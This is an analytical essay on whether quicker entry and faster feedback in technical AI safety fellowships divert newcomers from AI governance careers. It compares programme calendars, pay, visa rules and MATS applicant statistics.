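# Does faster entry into AI safety research draw people away from AI governance work?

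## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Some people in the field do technical research on how AI models work inside, how to train them to behave as intended, and how to test them for dangerous abilities. Others work on governance, meaning the laws, institutions and international agreements that constrain the companies building AI. Newcomers to either kind of work often start with a fellowship, a fixed-term and usually paid programme that gives them a mentor, a project or a placement.

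Some field-builders (the people who run such programmes and advise newcomers) think technical research and governance compete for the same people, and that technical research wins because newcomers can start sooner and find out sooner whether they are any good at it. On this view, someone who would have made a good policy analyst might spend the spring applying for jobs in Washington, hear nothing, and by autumn be running experiments on language models in Berkeley. If this happens a lot, governance is losing people for reasons unrelated to where they would do the most good, and quicker ways into governance would fix part of the problem. If it hardly ever happens, quicker governance programmes would mostly speed up people who were coming anyway, which might still be worth doing, but for a different reason.

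Diversion occurs when a person does technical research but would have done governance work if research had not offered faster entry or faster feedback. Entry time is the time from an application deadline to the first day of work or training. Feedback speed is how soon a newcomer learns whether their work is good or has had an effect.

The definition compares the actual world, where people can enter AI safety research faster than AI governance work, with one where entry into both is equally fast. Everything else is the same in both worlds, including the person's degree, passport, savings and opinions, and what each career pays. The counterfactual is what the person would do in the second world, and nobody can observe it.

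### Four links

The claim that diversion harms governance holds only if four things are true:

1. Technical research is quicker to enter than governance work, or gives quicker feedback.
2. People choosing a career notice the difference and respond to it.
3. Those who respond would otherwise have done governance work.
4. Governance work ends up short of people it needed.

Evidence that technical research is quicker to enter, and that some people cared about this, is not enough to show that it draws people away from governance work. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 newcomers go into technical research in a year, and 300 of them would have done something else had the start been slower. Of those 300, 180 would have kept a software job, 80 would have started an unrelated doctorate, and 40 would have gone into governance. Speed then changed the choices of 30% of the intake, but only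 4% of the intake was diverted from governance.

Whether 40 people would matter depends on how many people go into governance. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of what people in the field have published about hiring, Zurek (2026) guesses that governance fellowships produce somewhere in the mid-hundreds of fellows each year. Forty more would be noticeable. But if those programmes already turn away good applicants, most of the 40 would have displaced someone else. The loss to governance would then be the difference in quality between the people it missed and the people it got, which could be very small even if the diversion is real.

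It also matters what kind of people governance work is short of. In late 2025 MATS, a nonprofit that trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and reported that the main gap in governance candidates was policy knowledge combined with direct experience of government. A 23-year-old who picks interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) over a policy fellowship lacks that experience, so they would not have filled the gap this year, but they might have in five years. A shortage of experienced people today could therefore be the result of diversion some years ago, or just of the field being young.

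The case for a shortage looks stronger in technical governance, which is technical work that serves policy, such as developing methods for checking that a country keeps to an agreement on AI. *Technical governance*, by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes far more open roles than people qualified to fill them. Those qualified people are also the ones technical research can most easily use, so if diversion does damage anywhere, this is a likely place.

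"Quicker feedback" could mean feedback on a newcomer's ability or on the effect of their work. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* warns that policy research takes a long time to produce results, and that even afterwards it can be hard to tell whether the research made a difference. The same guide advises beginners to write something, show it to people whose judgement they respect, and reconsider working alone if a month or so brings no encouragement. A newcomer to governance research can therefore get early feedback on their ability but wait years to learn whether their work had an effect. This makes the claim that safety research offers quicker feedback much easier to defend for effect than for ability.

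### Technical research, governance research and policy practice

Governance work covers two different occupations. Governance research is the study of laws, institutions and policy for AI, mostly at think tanks, universities and nonprofits. Policy practice is work inside government or work to influence it directly, and includes agency jobs, legislative staff jobs and advocacy.

People starting in governance research work much as people starting in technical research do, with a mentor, a question and a draft. But 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* describes a long path to influence in policy practice, and generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because it usually takes so long to reach a senior one. Some posts also need a security clearance, which can take many months. Any large speed advantage for technical research is therefore probably over policy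 practice, and a comparison that groups policy practice with governance research will obscure it.

The distinction also rules out much of what looks like evidence. A common complaint is that AI safety trains, hires and gives status to "researchers" and neglects everyone else. Zurek makes a version of this complaint about leaders and operations staff, but also cautions that "research" in posts about hiring sometimes includes legal and policy research. Suppose one person writes papers on chip export rules at a think tank but would do more good on the staff of a Senate committee. Another would have joined that committee's staff but took up interpretability because they could start sooner. The complaint covers both because both are "researchers", but only the second has been lost to governance. The first is already doing governance work, though it may be the wrong kind. Similarly, the objection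 that AI governance has too many researchers for each advocate may well be right, but it concerns how people are divided within governance.

The recurring programmes do not sort neatly into the two camps either:

- MATS runs a funded 12-week research fellowship in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend), security and governance.
- GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, runs three-month fellowships in London and Washington for people starting or changing to careers in AI governance.
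- The IAPS AI Policy Fellowship belongs to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a nonprofit that researches national security, international strategy and the governance of computing power.
- The Horizon Fellowship, from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, places people in US policy jobs, according to the career guide *Policy and Governance*.

MATS is known as a technical programme, but one of its seven tracks is Policy and Governance, so counting every MATS fellow as a technical researcher would overstate how many people are drawn away from governance. Much of the training for governance work is also in research. Even GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, which prepares people for American policy careers, has each fellow do a research project. The exception at GovAI is the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, where fellows do work other than traditional research, some of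 it for outside bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

Some jobs will remain hard to classify. 80,000 Hours counts testing models for dangerous capabilities as technical governance, but many of the people who do it would call it technical research. A survey or alumni list can therefore appear to show more or less diversion depending on how it classifies evaluators, even when nobody has changed careers.

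### What diversion predicts, and what else could explain it

If diversion is common, people who could realistically enter either field should end up in technical research more often than their preferences would suggest. The effect should be strongest among people who cannot wait, such as students about to graduate, people living on savings and people whose visas are running out. Governance programmes should struggle to find qualified applicants. When a governance route gets faster, it should draw some people back from technical research.

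These predictions differ a lot in how well they test the claim. The one about qualified applicants is mostly a poor test, because selective programmes also leave places empty for unrelated reasons. Zurek found that at least a few governance fellowships took fewer people than they had room for, perhaps because too few applicants met the bar. But Zurek reports the same of many technical research fellowships, which nobody suspects of losing applicants to policy.

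Several other explanations would also put more people in technical research than in governance:

- People follow their degrees. A computer science graduate may never have been a serious candidate for governance, and some government posts ask for a law or policy degree. If this is the main story, the split between the routes should track what people studied and barely move when a programme changes its calendar.
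- Technical work pays better. 80,000 Hours notes that leading AI companies pay technical staff much more than think tanks or governments do, and that the gap widens with seniority. Raising governance salaries should then win people over, and an earlier start date should not.
- Most US federal jobs require citizenship. A Canadian or Indian researcher who never applied to one did not stay away because of the wait. (Clearances are a mixed case. They exclude some people outright and merely delay others, and the delay is a real part of entry time.)
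- Governance jobs cluster in a few cities, chiefly Washington and Brussels. On this account people who already live there, or can easily move, should choose governance more often whatever the calendars look like.
- Some people dislike politics. Many jobs in the US government are partisan, and 80,000 Hours advises readers to think honestly about whether they would thrive in Washington's culture of networking and status.
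- Some people simply believe that technical research matters more. They would choose it at any speed.
- Governance may have enough good applicants and too few places. People whom governance programmes reject then turn up in technical research, which looks exactly like diversion from outside. The remedy would be more places, and a quicker calendar would only fill the existing ones sooner.

More than one of these can be true of the same person, but faster entry diverted them only if it changed which field they chose. Someone who liked the early start but would have gone into technical research for the salary anyway was not diverted. This is one reason to distrust people's own accounts of what influenced them, since a newcomer can truthfully report that speed mattered to them even if it didn't change where they ended up.

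### How close each kind of evidence comes

The best evidence would come from a change in the speed of one route while everything else stayed the same. Suppose a governance fellowship cut the wait between its application deadline and the first day from six months to two, and kept the same stipend, city and number of places. If people who had been heading for technical research then joined the fellowship instead, that would be strong evidence that speed diverts people. An even stronger test would be to offer the early start to a randomly chosen half of the successful applicants and see whether more of the other half took technical work while they waited. Real changes rarely isolate the effect of speed, because a programme that speeds up often grows and advertises more in the same year, and interest in AI policy rises and falls with the news.

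A weaker test is to look at programmes where entry is equally fast for both fields. ERA:AI, a ten-week fellowship in Cambridge, has three tracks (AI governance, technical AI governance and technical AI safety) with the same application deadline and start date, so entry time can't explain why an applicant there prefers the technical safety track. If ERA's applicants favoured technical work as strongly as similar people do elsewhere, that would count against entry time as the cause. Feedback speed could still be a cause, though, and a single programme attracts a particular kind of applicant.

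Another kind of evidence is what people say they would have done instead. The most useful question is whether they would have taken a governance place that started on the same day and gave them feedback as soon. Asking "What would you have done without this programme?" removes the programme altogether, whereas diversion concerns what people would choose if the programme still existed but were no longer faster. It is better to ask before the decision, because afterwards people have had time to rationalise it. Application forms can capture second choices early. MATS lets applicants choose more than one track at the first stage, so anyone who selects both a technical track and Policy and Governance has recorded a second choice before learning the outcome.

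Later job moves are harder to interpret. A technical researcher who takes a policy job after three years probably could have gone into governance at the start, so it is plausible that technical research diverted them. But they might also have made the same move if technical research were a sensible first step into governance, and 80,000 Hours lists technical AI safety among the fields that can lay a foundation for policy research. In that case, the person reached governance later but better trained. Staying in technical research is ambiguous evidence too, since those who stay may have been diverted permanently or may never have wanted to do anything else.

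Applicant counts are even weaker evidence. They don't show how many applicants to a technical programme were also considering governance work, which could be all of them or none. A person who applies to six programmes is also counted in six totals. Counts can help show whether governance is short of applicants or short of places, but only if we know how many applicants were good enough to accept.

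The weakest evidence is the impressions of advisers and employers. They often know a great deal, but advisers meet the people who ask for advice, and employers meet the people who apply. Someone who was diverted from governance did neither, or did so only at a technical organisation. MATS calls the result of its 23 interviews a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study", and notes that fewer of the interviews dealt with governance. Such impressions are still useful because there is little better evidence. Zurek found almost no public information on the hiring needs of governance organisations.

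## How entry time and feedback could pull people toward research

The first of the four links is that technical research is quicker to enter, which anyone can check against the dates programmes announce. MATS is known mainly for technical research, so its calendar is a fair benchmark for that field. Applications for its Autumn 2026 fellowship closed on 7 June, and the fellowship started 113 days later, on 28 September. For Winter 2027, the deadline was set for 6 September and the start for 19 January, 135 days later.

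Some governance fellowship rounds are slower than this and others are faster. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* had a deadline of 12 July 2026 for a start on 18 January 2027, a gap of 190 days. The gap for GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* was 99 days. IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* starts on 22 February, 148 days after the 27 September deadline given by Ogar (2026) in *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) AI Policy Fellowship 2027 (Fully-funded)*, a listing on the website Opportunity Desk. For the previous round, Mansoura University's *IAPS AI Policy Fellowship 2026* gives a deadline of 2 February and a start of 1 June, a gap of 119 days.

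The Horizon Fellowship, which leads to US policy jobs, has a much longer timeline. Ogar (2025), in *Horizon Fellowship 2026 (Fully-funded)*, lists an application deadline of 28 August 2025, part-time training from January 2026 and a placement that typically begins in the summer. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* lists nearly the same dates a year later. In 2026 Horizon also ran two quicker programmes: a Career Accelerator (La Follette School, *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*) and a fellowship for experienced people (Ogar, 2026, *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*).

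| Programme | Work it leads to | Deadline | Decisions | Start | Entry time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI DC Summer 2026 | Governance research | 1 Mar 2026 | – | 8 Jun 2026 | 99 days |
| MATS Autumn 2026 | Technical and governance research | 7 Jun 2026 | – | 28 Sep 2026 | 113 days |
| IAPS Summer 2026 | Governance work | 2 Feb 2026 | – | 1 Jun 2026 | 119 days |
| ERA Winter 2027 | Technical and governance research | 13 Sep 2026 | – | 18 Jan 2027 | 127 days |
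| MATS Winter 2027 | Technical and governance research | 6 Sep 2026 | Early to mid-Nov | 19 Jan 2027 | 135 days |
| IAPS Spring 2027 | Governance work | 27 Sep 2026 | Early Dec | 22 Feb 2027 | 148 days |
| GovAI Winter 2027 | Governance work | 12 Jul 2026 | Oct | 18 Jan 2027 | 190 days |
| GovAI Summer 2027 | Governance work | 22 Nov 2026 | – | 7 Jun 2027 | 197 days |
| Horizon Fellowship 2026 | Government and think-tank posts | 28 Aug 2025 | – | Training Jan 2026, post typically summer | 4 months to training, 9 to 12 to a post |
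| Horizon Fellowship 2027 | Government and think-tank posts | 30 Aug 2026 | Most by end of Nov | Training Jan 2027, post typically summer | 4 months to training, 9 to 12 to a post |
| Horizon Career Accelerator | Help with finding a policy job | 21 Jun 2026 | Aug or Sep | Sep 2026 | 10 to 14 weeks |
| Horizon AI Rapid Response | Executive-branch posts | 22 Jul 2026 | – | "As soon as possible" | No fixed date |

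### Where the gap lies

The five governance-only rounds average 151 days, compared with 125 for the three MATS and ERA rounds. The difference is less than four weeks and comes entirely from two slow GovAI rounds. Without them, the governance-only average is 122 days. At both MATS and ERA, governance and technical fellows start on the same day.

Even GovAI's longer wait matters less than it seems, because its Winter 2027 fellows start one day before MATS's. GovAI requires an earlier application, which disadvantages people who decide late. Someone who decided to apply in late August 2026 had missed GovAI's winter deadline by about six weeks, but could still have applied to MATS, ERA or IAPS and been doing governance research by January or February.

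GovAI has also, without meaning to, set up something close to a test of the claim. The wait for its Washington summer fellowship was 99 days in 2026 and will be 197 in 2027, because GovAI moved the deadline from March to the previous November. If speed really diverts people, the longer wait should cost GovAI some applicants who would have come in 2026. (An earlier deadline might also attract people who like to plan ahead, so a change in the applicant total alone wouldn't settle much.)

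How often a programme takes applications probably matters more than how long it takes to process them. MATS moved to three fellowships a year in 2026. GovAI runs its London and Washington fellowships twice a year, and Horizon has taken applications for its main fellowship once a year, in late summer. If deadlines were evenly spaced, someone who decided to apply on a random day would wait on average two months for the next MATS deadline, three for GovAI's and six for Horizon's. Adding the entry times in the table gives roughly six months from decision to first day at MATS, nine at GovAI on its newer calendar, and 15 to 18 for a Horizon post. The difference in frequency therefore slightly widens the gap in entry time between technical and governance research, and greatly widens the gap between any research fellowship and a Horizon post.

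The Horizon gap should still be given somewhat less weight than its length implies. Horizon's training is remote and designed to fit around a job, so fellows can keep earning until their placement starts. New graduates also have less at stake in choosing between Horizon and MATS. According to Binghamton University's notice, junior fellows, who typically have under three years of full-time work and no PhD, can go only to think tanks, for six months. A 22-year-old who picks MATS over Horizon therefore gives up a think-tank place rather than one in a Senate office.

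Horizon's quicker programmes close part of the gap for some people. The AI Rapid Response Fellowship places people in executive-branch offices to work on AI security, but it typically requires at least two to six years of relevant experience. That rules out most newcomers, the group that speed supposedly diverts. The Career Accelerator has no minimum experience and started within about three months of its deadline. It provides a mentor, introductions to hiring managers and up to $100,000 in funding per participant, but participants still have to find the job themselves. The La Follette School notice gives the example of a mid-career applicant who needs money to bridge a transition of three to 12 months, which suggests Horizon expects the search to take about that long.

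Some posts in Congress start sooner. TechCongress offered late, rolling applications for congressional placements beginning in January 2026, and told candidates that it wasn't advertising the opportunity widely (*Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*). A well-connected applicant could therefore have had a much shorter wait than the official calendars imply, but newcomers are the least likely to hear about such openings.

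The order in which programmes announce decisions could also divert people, even when the programmes start in the same month. For the coming winter, GovAI expects to decide in October and MATS in early to mid-November. Horizon plans to make most offers by the end of November, and IAPS expects to finish selecting in early December. Someone who prefers IAPS might get a MATS offer for a technical project on 10 November, have a fortnight to answer, and accept because the offer is certain. GovAI invites applicants who need a decision by a particular date to get in touch, and other governance programmes could do the same with little effort.

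### Feedback on ability and on effect

Newcomers to technical research start getting feedback before a training program admits them. Applicants to the empirical track at MATS take one or two standardised assessments of their research taste and their ability to implement technical work, and those who advance may also do interviews and work tests for mentors. Those admitted spend 12 weeks on a project with a mentor, and many produce publishable work. MATS counts more than 215 research publications over the past four years. Much of the work also involves running code, so someone who builds a detector for deceptive answers finds out that afternoon if it performs no better than chance, without waiting for anyone's opinion.

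Governance fellows get early feedback as well, but more of it is other people's judgement. GovAI's Washington fellows spend two weeks exploring the field, settle on a proposal with their supervisors, and then meet them weekly. IAPS gives each fellow weekly coaching, feedback on drafts and a final presentation. After three months, a fellow at any of these programmes should know what at least one experienced person thinks of their work. Technical research has an advantage because experiments also provide feedback, which doesn't depend on a supervisor's taste or free time.

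The stronger version of the feedback argument is about whether people can tell what effect their work had. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that an unnamed grantmaker in AI governance called feedback loops in policy work "weak and long". The grantmaker argued that even people who work directly in advocacy learn little about which of their actions helped, and that advocates often disagree strongly about this. The argument was a defence of hiring grantmakers with little advocacy experience, and Zurek discloses that the grantmaker had entered grantmaking early in their own career. Someone in that position has a reason to think experience teaches little. But the point about disagreement doesn't depend on who makes it, and 80,000 Hours' warning about policy research also supports the argument.

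A publication is also poor feedback on a project's effect. Acceptance at a conference means that a few reviewers thought the work sound and interesting. It doesn't show that any developer will use the method, or that the method will still work on much more capable systems. Technical researchers may wait as long as policy analysts to learn whether their work reduced the risk, which is the question that matters most, though they pass more milestones on the way.

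Milestones in technical research can draw people away from governance even if those milestones don't measure anything important. If anything, that would make the diversion worse, because someone who moves for the clearer feedback may know no more about their impact than before.

Policy practice also has milestones, which this comparison tends to leave out. America's Future (2026) lists writing legislation and preparing committee hearings among the duties of TechCongress fellows. A fellow who drafts questions for a hearing can see within weeks whether a senator asks them. Like a conference acceptance, this feedback is weak evidence of the work's eventual effect on AI.

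The feedback most applicants get is a rejection, which is hard to learn from, and a single rejection is weak evidence of low ability. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* notes that reviewers at the largest fellowships have very little time for each application, and that even the best selection methods correlate only moderately with job performance. MATS encourages people to reapply and routinely accepts candidates who have applied many times.

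First-hand accounts of choosing between the two fields are scarce, and the existing ones don't describe faster entry drawing people away from governance. One participant in Horizon's Career Accelerator had imagined that moving into Washington policy would take years, and credited the programme with helping to launch their policy career within months. Horizon chose that testimonial to advertise the programme, so we can't judge from it how typical the experience is. It does suggest that people may be put off because they overestimate how long entry takes, in which case publishing realistic timelines would help even if entry became no faster.

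However, at least one person has moved into governance after completing a programme known for technical research. According to IAPS, Severin Field worked as an engineer at Intel and completed the MATS fellowship before joining the IAPS fellowship, where he contributed to a report on democratic oversight of AI.

### Fellowships as permission

Some field-builders think people are drawn to research more by its visibility than by how quickly they can enter it. Newcomers looking for a way into AI safety find a long list of research fellowships, with deadlines, stipends and famous mentors. There is no comparable list for becoming a legislative aide or running an advocacy campaign. Newcomers therefore take the fellowships as a sign that people like them are supposed to do research, and research looks like the easiest way to be useful. Few people send cold emails asking for other kinds of work, because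 no institution has invited them to.

On this account, the effect also compounds. Fellows meet employers and prove their commitment, so they have an advantage later, even for jobs that involve no research. Other newcomers notice who gets hired and apply to research fellowships too.

Like the wider complaint about "researchers", this argument counts governance research as research. At most, it shows that safety research and governance research both draw people away from policy practice, advocacy and management. GovAI's research fellowships would then do so too.

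People with hiring experience have objected that the field already puts considerable effort into training people for government and policy, and that policy expertise carries fairly high status. If so, the neglected roles are mainly in leadership, management and communications, and governance is a poor example of the complaint. They also argue that employers have good reasons to prefer former researchers as managers of technical teams, because it is much easier to teach a researcher to manage people than to teach an experienced manager enough mathematics and machine learning to set priorities. They concede part of the point about recognition, since a reviewer knows what success at MATS looks like and may overlook an equally good record from somewhere unfamiliar.

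Research fellowships reject nearly everyone who applies, so they are not the easiest path for most people. Supporters of the argument accept this and say that fellowships draw people away from governance by appearing to be the easiest path. But then many of the people drawn in never do technical research. Someone who spends a year on failed fellowship applications and then returns to a software job may well be a loss to governance, but the definition of diversion wouldn't count them. Such people could easily outnumber those who go on to do technical research.

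According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, most organisers of university AI safety groups still aim to become researchers, but more of them have been considering field-building careers since Kairos, an organisation that supports such groups, began working on this. The evidence is anecdotal, but it is the best support for the idea that people consider a career once someone shows it to them. That idea has nothing to do with how fast the career starts.

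### What a delay costs: an invented example

A hypothetical software engineer could take a technical fellowship now or a policy post eight months later. Eight months is about the longest gap the programs' calendars allow, between a quick MATS round and a late Horizon placement. The engineer thinks their work will matter only until advanced AI arrives, and wants to do as much good as possible before then.

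If they expect that to take ten years, waiting eight months uses up 7% of their useful time, compared with 22% if they expect it to take three years.

Let T be the horizon, d the delay, and g and r the good they would do per year in governance and in research. Governance is the better choice when g × (T − d) is greater than r × T. With a ten-year horizon, governance has to be about 7% more valuable per year to make up for the wait. With a three-year horizon it has to be about 29% more valuable. (That is more than 22% because all the compensation has to come from the 28 months that remain.)

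People's guesses about their own impact are rarely accurate to within 7%. An engineer with a ten-year horizon who changes fields because of this delay must already have been close to indifferent, so by their own estimate governance loses little if they leave. An engineer with a three-year horizon might expect to have 20% more impact in governance and still choose research. The delay should therefore matter most to people who expect advanced AI soon.

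For governance research, the numbers are much smaller. The difference in entry time between GovAI's Winter 2027 round and MATS's is 55 days, which is 1.5% of ten years and 5% of three years. Few well-informed people seem likely to choose a field on that basis.

The example leaves out considerations on both sides. Early work may be worth more than late work, which would make waiting more harmful. But people can usually do something useful while they wait. The engineer could keep their job, write about policy, or do a short technical fellowship. Someone living on savings may also care far more about eight months of rent than about 7% of their lifetime impact. Funding during the wait would help that person, and Horizon's Career Accelerator already offers it to some people.

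People who expect advanced AI very soon have another reason to avoid government, because it takes a long time to rise from a junior post. Quicker entry wouldn't change that, since an engineer who expects advanced AI in three years would have little influence by then even if they started the job tomorrow.

All of this assumes that the engineer gets in. If they instead have an independent 5% chance in each round, their chance of getting in at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. After a year of applying, six in seven such applicants would still not have a place at a programme with three rounds a year, compared with 19 in 20 at a programme with one round a year and the same odds.

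If rounds were independent, an applicant with a 30% chance per round would get in within three tries about two times in three. Real rounds aren't independent, because reviewers respond to qualities that persist between rounds, so fast entry mostly benefits strong applicants. These are also the people governance employers most want, so diverting a few of them could matter more than one would expect from the averages.

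### Rival causes

Degree background probably affects which field people choose more than timing does. Computer scientists face lower barriers to governance work than political scientists face to technical research. A computer scientist can apply to most governance fellowships. GovAI lists engineering and computer science among the relevant backgrounds, and IAPS requires no policy experience. A political scientist who applies to the empirical track at MATS faces a coding assessment of three to five hours. The people who could realistically do either kind of work are therefore mostly technical graduates, and their training, friends and professors all steer them toward technical work before deadlines affect their choice.

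Pay also favours technical research, but only later on. Washington fellows at GovAI get $21,000 for three months, while MATS pays $19,200 for 12 weeks and provides free housing. Horizon's 2027 fellows will have a base salary of $130,000 a year, or $78,000 for junior fellows. Starting pay therefore gives people little reason to choose technical research over governance, though the company salary that could follow might attract them. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives only two reasons why university organisers aim for research, neither of which is speed: they usually study computer science or a related subject, and technical jobs tend to pay better.

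The effect of citizenship and clearance rules is harder to separate from that of speed, because many of the jobs that take longer to enter also have these rules. The AI Rapid Response Fellowship requires US citizenship, and so does TechCongress, according to America's Future. Horizon accepted permanent residents for its 2026 fellowship, but Ogar notes that non-citizens may be ineligible for placements that need a clearance. MATS, by contrast, covers the cost of a J-1 visa for fellows who need one.

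For fellowships, visa rules limit where foreign applicants can work more than which field they can enter. GovAI doesn't sponsor visas for its Washington fellowship, but it can sponsor three-month visas for its London fellowship, which offers much the same kind of work. Foreign applicants therefore still have a way to do governance research, though they mostly can't work for the US government.

Having to live in a capital is a weaker explanation for why people choose research over governance at the start of a career than later. MATS mainly wants its fellows in Berkeley or London, so its technical fellows usually have to move too. IAPS lets fellows work remotely after two weeks in Washington, which makes it one of the easier programmes for someone with a family or a lease. Government posts restrict where people live more. Horizon's fellows must live in the Washington area for the whole placement,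 often a year or more, and a career in federal policy may keep them there permanently.

The most useful people to study are therefore US citizens with technical degrees who already live near Washington, because citizenship and location can't explain their choices and their degrees leave both fields open. If large numbers of them chose technical fellowships over government posts, the main explanations left would be pay, a belief that technical work matters more, and the wait. Paying Horizon fellows from the day they accept would help show whether people avoid the wait because they dislike it or because they can't afford it.

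## How many people apply to technical and to governance fellowships

Faster entry into technical research can only draw away from governance people who could go into either field, and the closest thing to a count of them comes from MATS. Its applicants fill in one form and tick every track that interests them, so technical research and governance share one pool of applicants. For Summer 2026, 2,203 people applied and 126 (5.7%) got offers.

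These figures come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of an unsigned analysis that is not on MATS's website. The analysis's overview page, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), is dated 10 May and makes detailed recommendations for selecting the next cohort, so the writer probably worked for MATS or had access to its data. MATS's own statements are less precise but agree with the analysis. MATS tells prospective applicants that it selects about 4–7% of applicants, and its *Summer 2026* page announced 120 fellows, which is about what 126 offers should produce.

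The tables look more reliable than the commentary on them. According to the commentary, people who ticked the Compute Infrastructure track got through most stages at higher rates than people who ticked Empirical. In the table beside it, they did worse at every stage. (Another page of the analysis, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, gives 2,210 completed applications. The difference is seven people who each appear twice in the raw data.)

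### One pool, five tracks

| Track | Ticked it | Reached final stage | Ranked by a mentor | Got an offer | Offers as share of those who ticked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 147 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 75 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and Strategy | 445 | 201 | 30 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical Governance | 373 | 157 | 25 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Compute Infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 14 | 6 | 2.2% |
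| All applicants | 2,203 | 804 | 189 | 126 | 5.7% |

The two governance tracks are "Policy and Strategy" and "Technical Governance". If nobody ticked both, 818 people (445 + 373) were interested in governance, or 37% of the pool. If the two groups overlapped as much as possible, the number was about 445, or 20%. The Empirical track attracted 76%. Entry time can't explain that preference, because all the tracks had the same deadline and start date. But people mostly know MATS as a technical programme, so many of those who prefer governance may have applied elsewhere.

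The number of people who ticked both a governance track and a technical one would be more useful for testing diversion, but it can't be worked out from these totals. Only 520 applicants left Empirical unticked, so if more than 520 ticked a governance track, some of them must have ticked Empirical too. Otherwise, the overlap could be anything from none of them to all of them. Anyone with the original data could quickly count it.

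The offer counts also overlap. They add up to 186, though MATS made only 126 offers, because someone who ticked three tracks and got one offer is counted three times. The 17 offers listed under Policy and Strategy went to people who had ticked that track, but the offers could have come from any mentor, perhaps for a project on interpretability, so the number of actual policy places could be quite different. We can say only that between 20 and 37 of the people with offers (16% to 29%) had ticked a governance track.

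The number of people mentors ranked is a better guide to whether MATS was short of good governance applicants. In the final stage, each mentor or research group ranked the applicants it wanted. The 126 who got offers came from the top of those lists, and the other 63 went on a waitlist. The waitlist included 13 of the 30 ranked applicants who had ticked Policy and Strategy (43%), five of the 25 who had ticked Technical Governance (20%), and 40 of the 147 who had ticked Empirical (27%). So mentors wanted more of the people interested in policy than MATS had places for. The difference between Policy and Strategy and Empirical is less certain, because 30 people is a small sample. Theory had a higher waitlist rate than both.

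Some evidence points the other way. Mentors ranked only 15% of the final-stage applicants who had ticked Policy and Strategy, compared with 23% of those who had ticked Empirical. The policy applicants may have been weaker, or MATS may have had few policy mentors to rank them. We can't tell without knowing the number of mentors in each track.

Later rounds won't be directly comparable with this one, because MATS reorganised its tracks for Autumn 2026. Policy and Governance is now separate from Strategy and Forecasting, and Technical Governance is no longer a track of its own.

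### What other programmes report

The main routes into governance have the least public information. GovAI, IAPS and Horizon describe their selection process in some detail when they invite applications, but don't say how many people apply. TechCongress and Talos, a European policy fellowship, don't seem to have published counts for their latest rounds either. Nor do two prominent technical programmes: Astra, run by the Berkeley research centre Constellation, and the AI company Anthropic's fellowship.

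Most of the available figures come from programmes that cover both technical and governance work. Pivotal runs a nine-week fellowship in London for people who want a research or policy career in AI safety. It typically accepts around 3% of applicants and planned for about 25 fellows in summer 2026, which implies roughly 800 applicants.

ERA may be even more competitive. A rejected applicant, commenting under *Apply to the Cambridge ERA:AI Winter 2026 Fellowship*, wrote that more than 3,000 people had apparently applied for 30 places. The applicant and blogger yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, believed that ERA had made offers to about 1% of applicants. These figures are consistent, but both may come from the same source. ERA's *About the Fellowship* confirms only that the top 20% or so get a first interview. With 3,000 applicants that would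 be 600 interviews, which is plausible because, according to yeedrag, the first interview was a recording, with 30 seconds to think and five minutes to answer.

Two smaller programmes publish exact or nearly exact counts. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 240 applications for 14 places in a fellowship on how AI agents cooperate and collude. Tech Policy Press's *Fellowship Program 2025* reports over 800 applications for nine places in a fellowship for writing about technology and democracy, including AI governance.

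For two of the governance programmes, only the number of places is available, not the number of applicants. IAPS expects to take up to 45 fellows in Spring 2027. Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site with automated fact-checking, lists 27 fellows in Horizon's 2025 cohort and attributes the figure to Horizon. Some of those 27 will have worked on technologies other than AI, since Binghamton University's notice describes a fellowship for emerging technology in general, and past placements include a national commission on biotechnology.

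| Programme | Field | Applicants | Places | Acceptance rate | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS Summer 2026 | Mostly technical | 2,203 | 126 offers | 5.7% | Unsigned analysis |
| Cooperative AI PhD 2026 | Mostly technical | 240 | 14 | 5.8% | Cooperative AI Foundation |
| Pivotal, summer 2026 | Both | About 800 (implied) | About 25 | About 3% | Pivotal |
| ERA Winter 2026 | Both | Over 3,000 | 30 | About 1% | A rejected applicant |
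| Tech Policy Press 2025 | Policy writing | Over 800 | 9 | About 1% | Tech Policy Press |
| IAPS Spring 2027 | Governance | – | Up to 45 | – | IAPS |
| Horizon 2025 | Policy jobs | – | 27 | – | Longterm Wiki |

These figures are not evidence that governance gets fewer applicants per place than technical research. If anything, governance appears to get more, but the only programme purely about policy with an applicant count is in journalism, which makes it a poor guide to who applies for a job in a Senate office.

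### Places per year

Technical research has far more training places than governance. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026, compared with a number in the mid-hundreds for governance fellowships. If "mid-hundreds" means 400 to 600, governance would account for 14% to 23% of the combined total.

Governance's share of the places is close to its share of interest among MATS applicants, who gave the two governance tracks 24% of their ticks. The comparison is rough, because ticking a track takes almost no time while a fellowship takes three months, and because MATS applicants probably lean more towards technical work than other people who want to reduce risks from AI. If so, governance has a smaller share of the places than of the interest among everyone who wants to reduce those risks.

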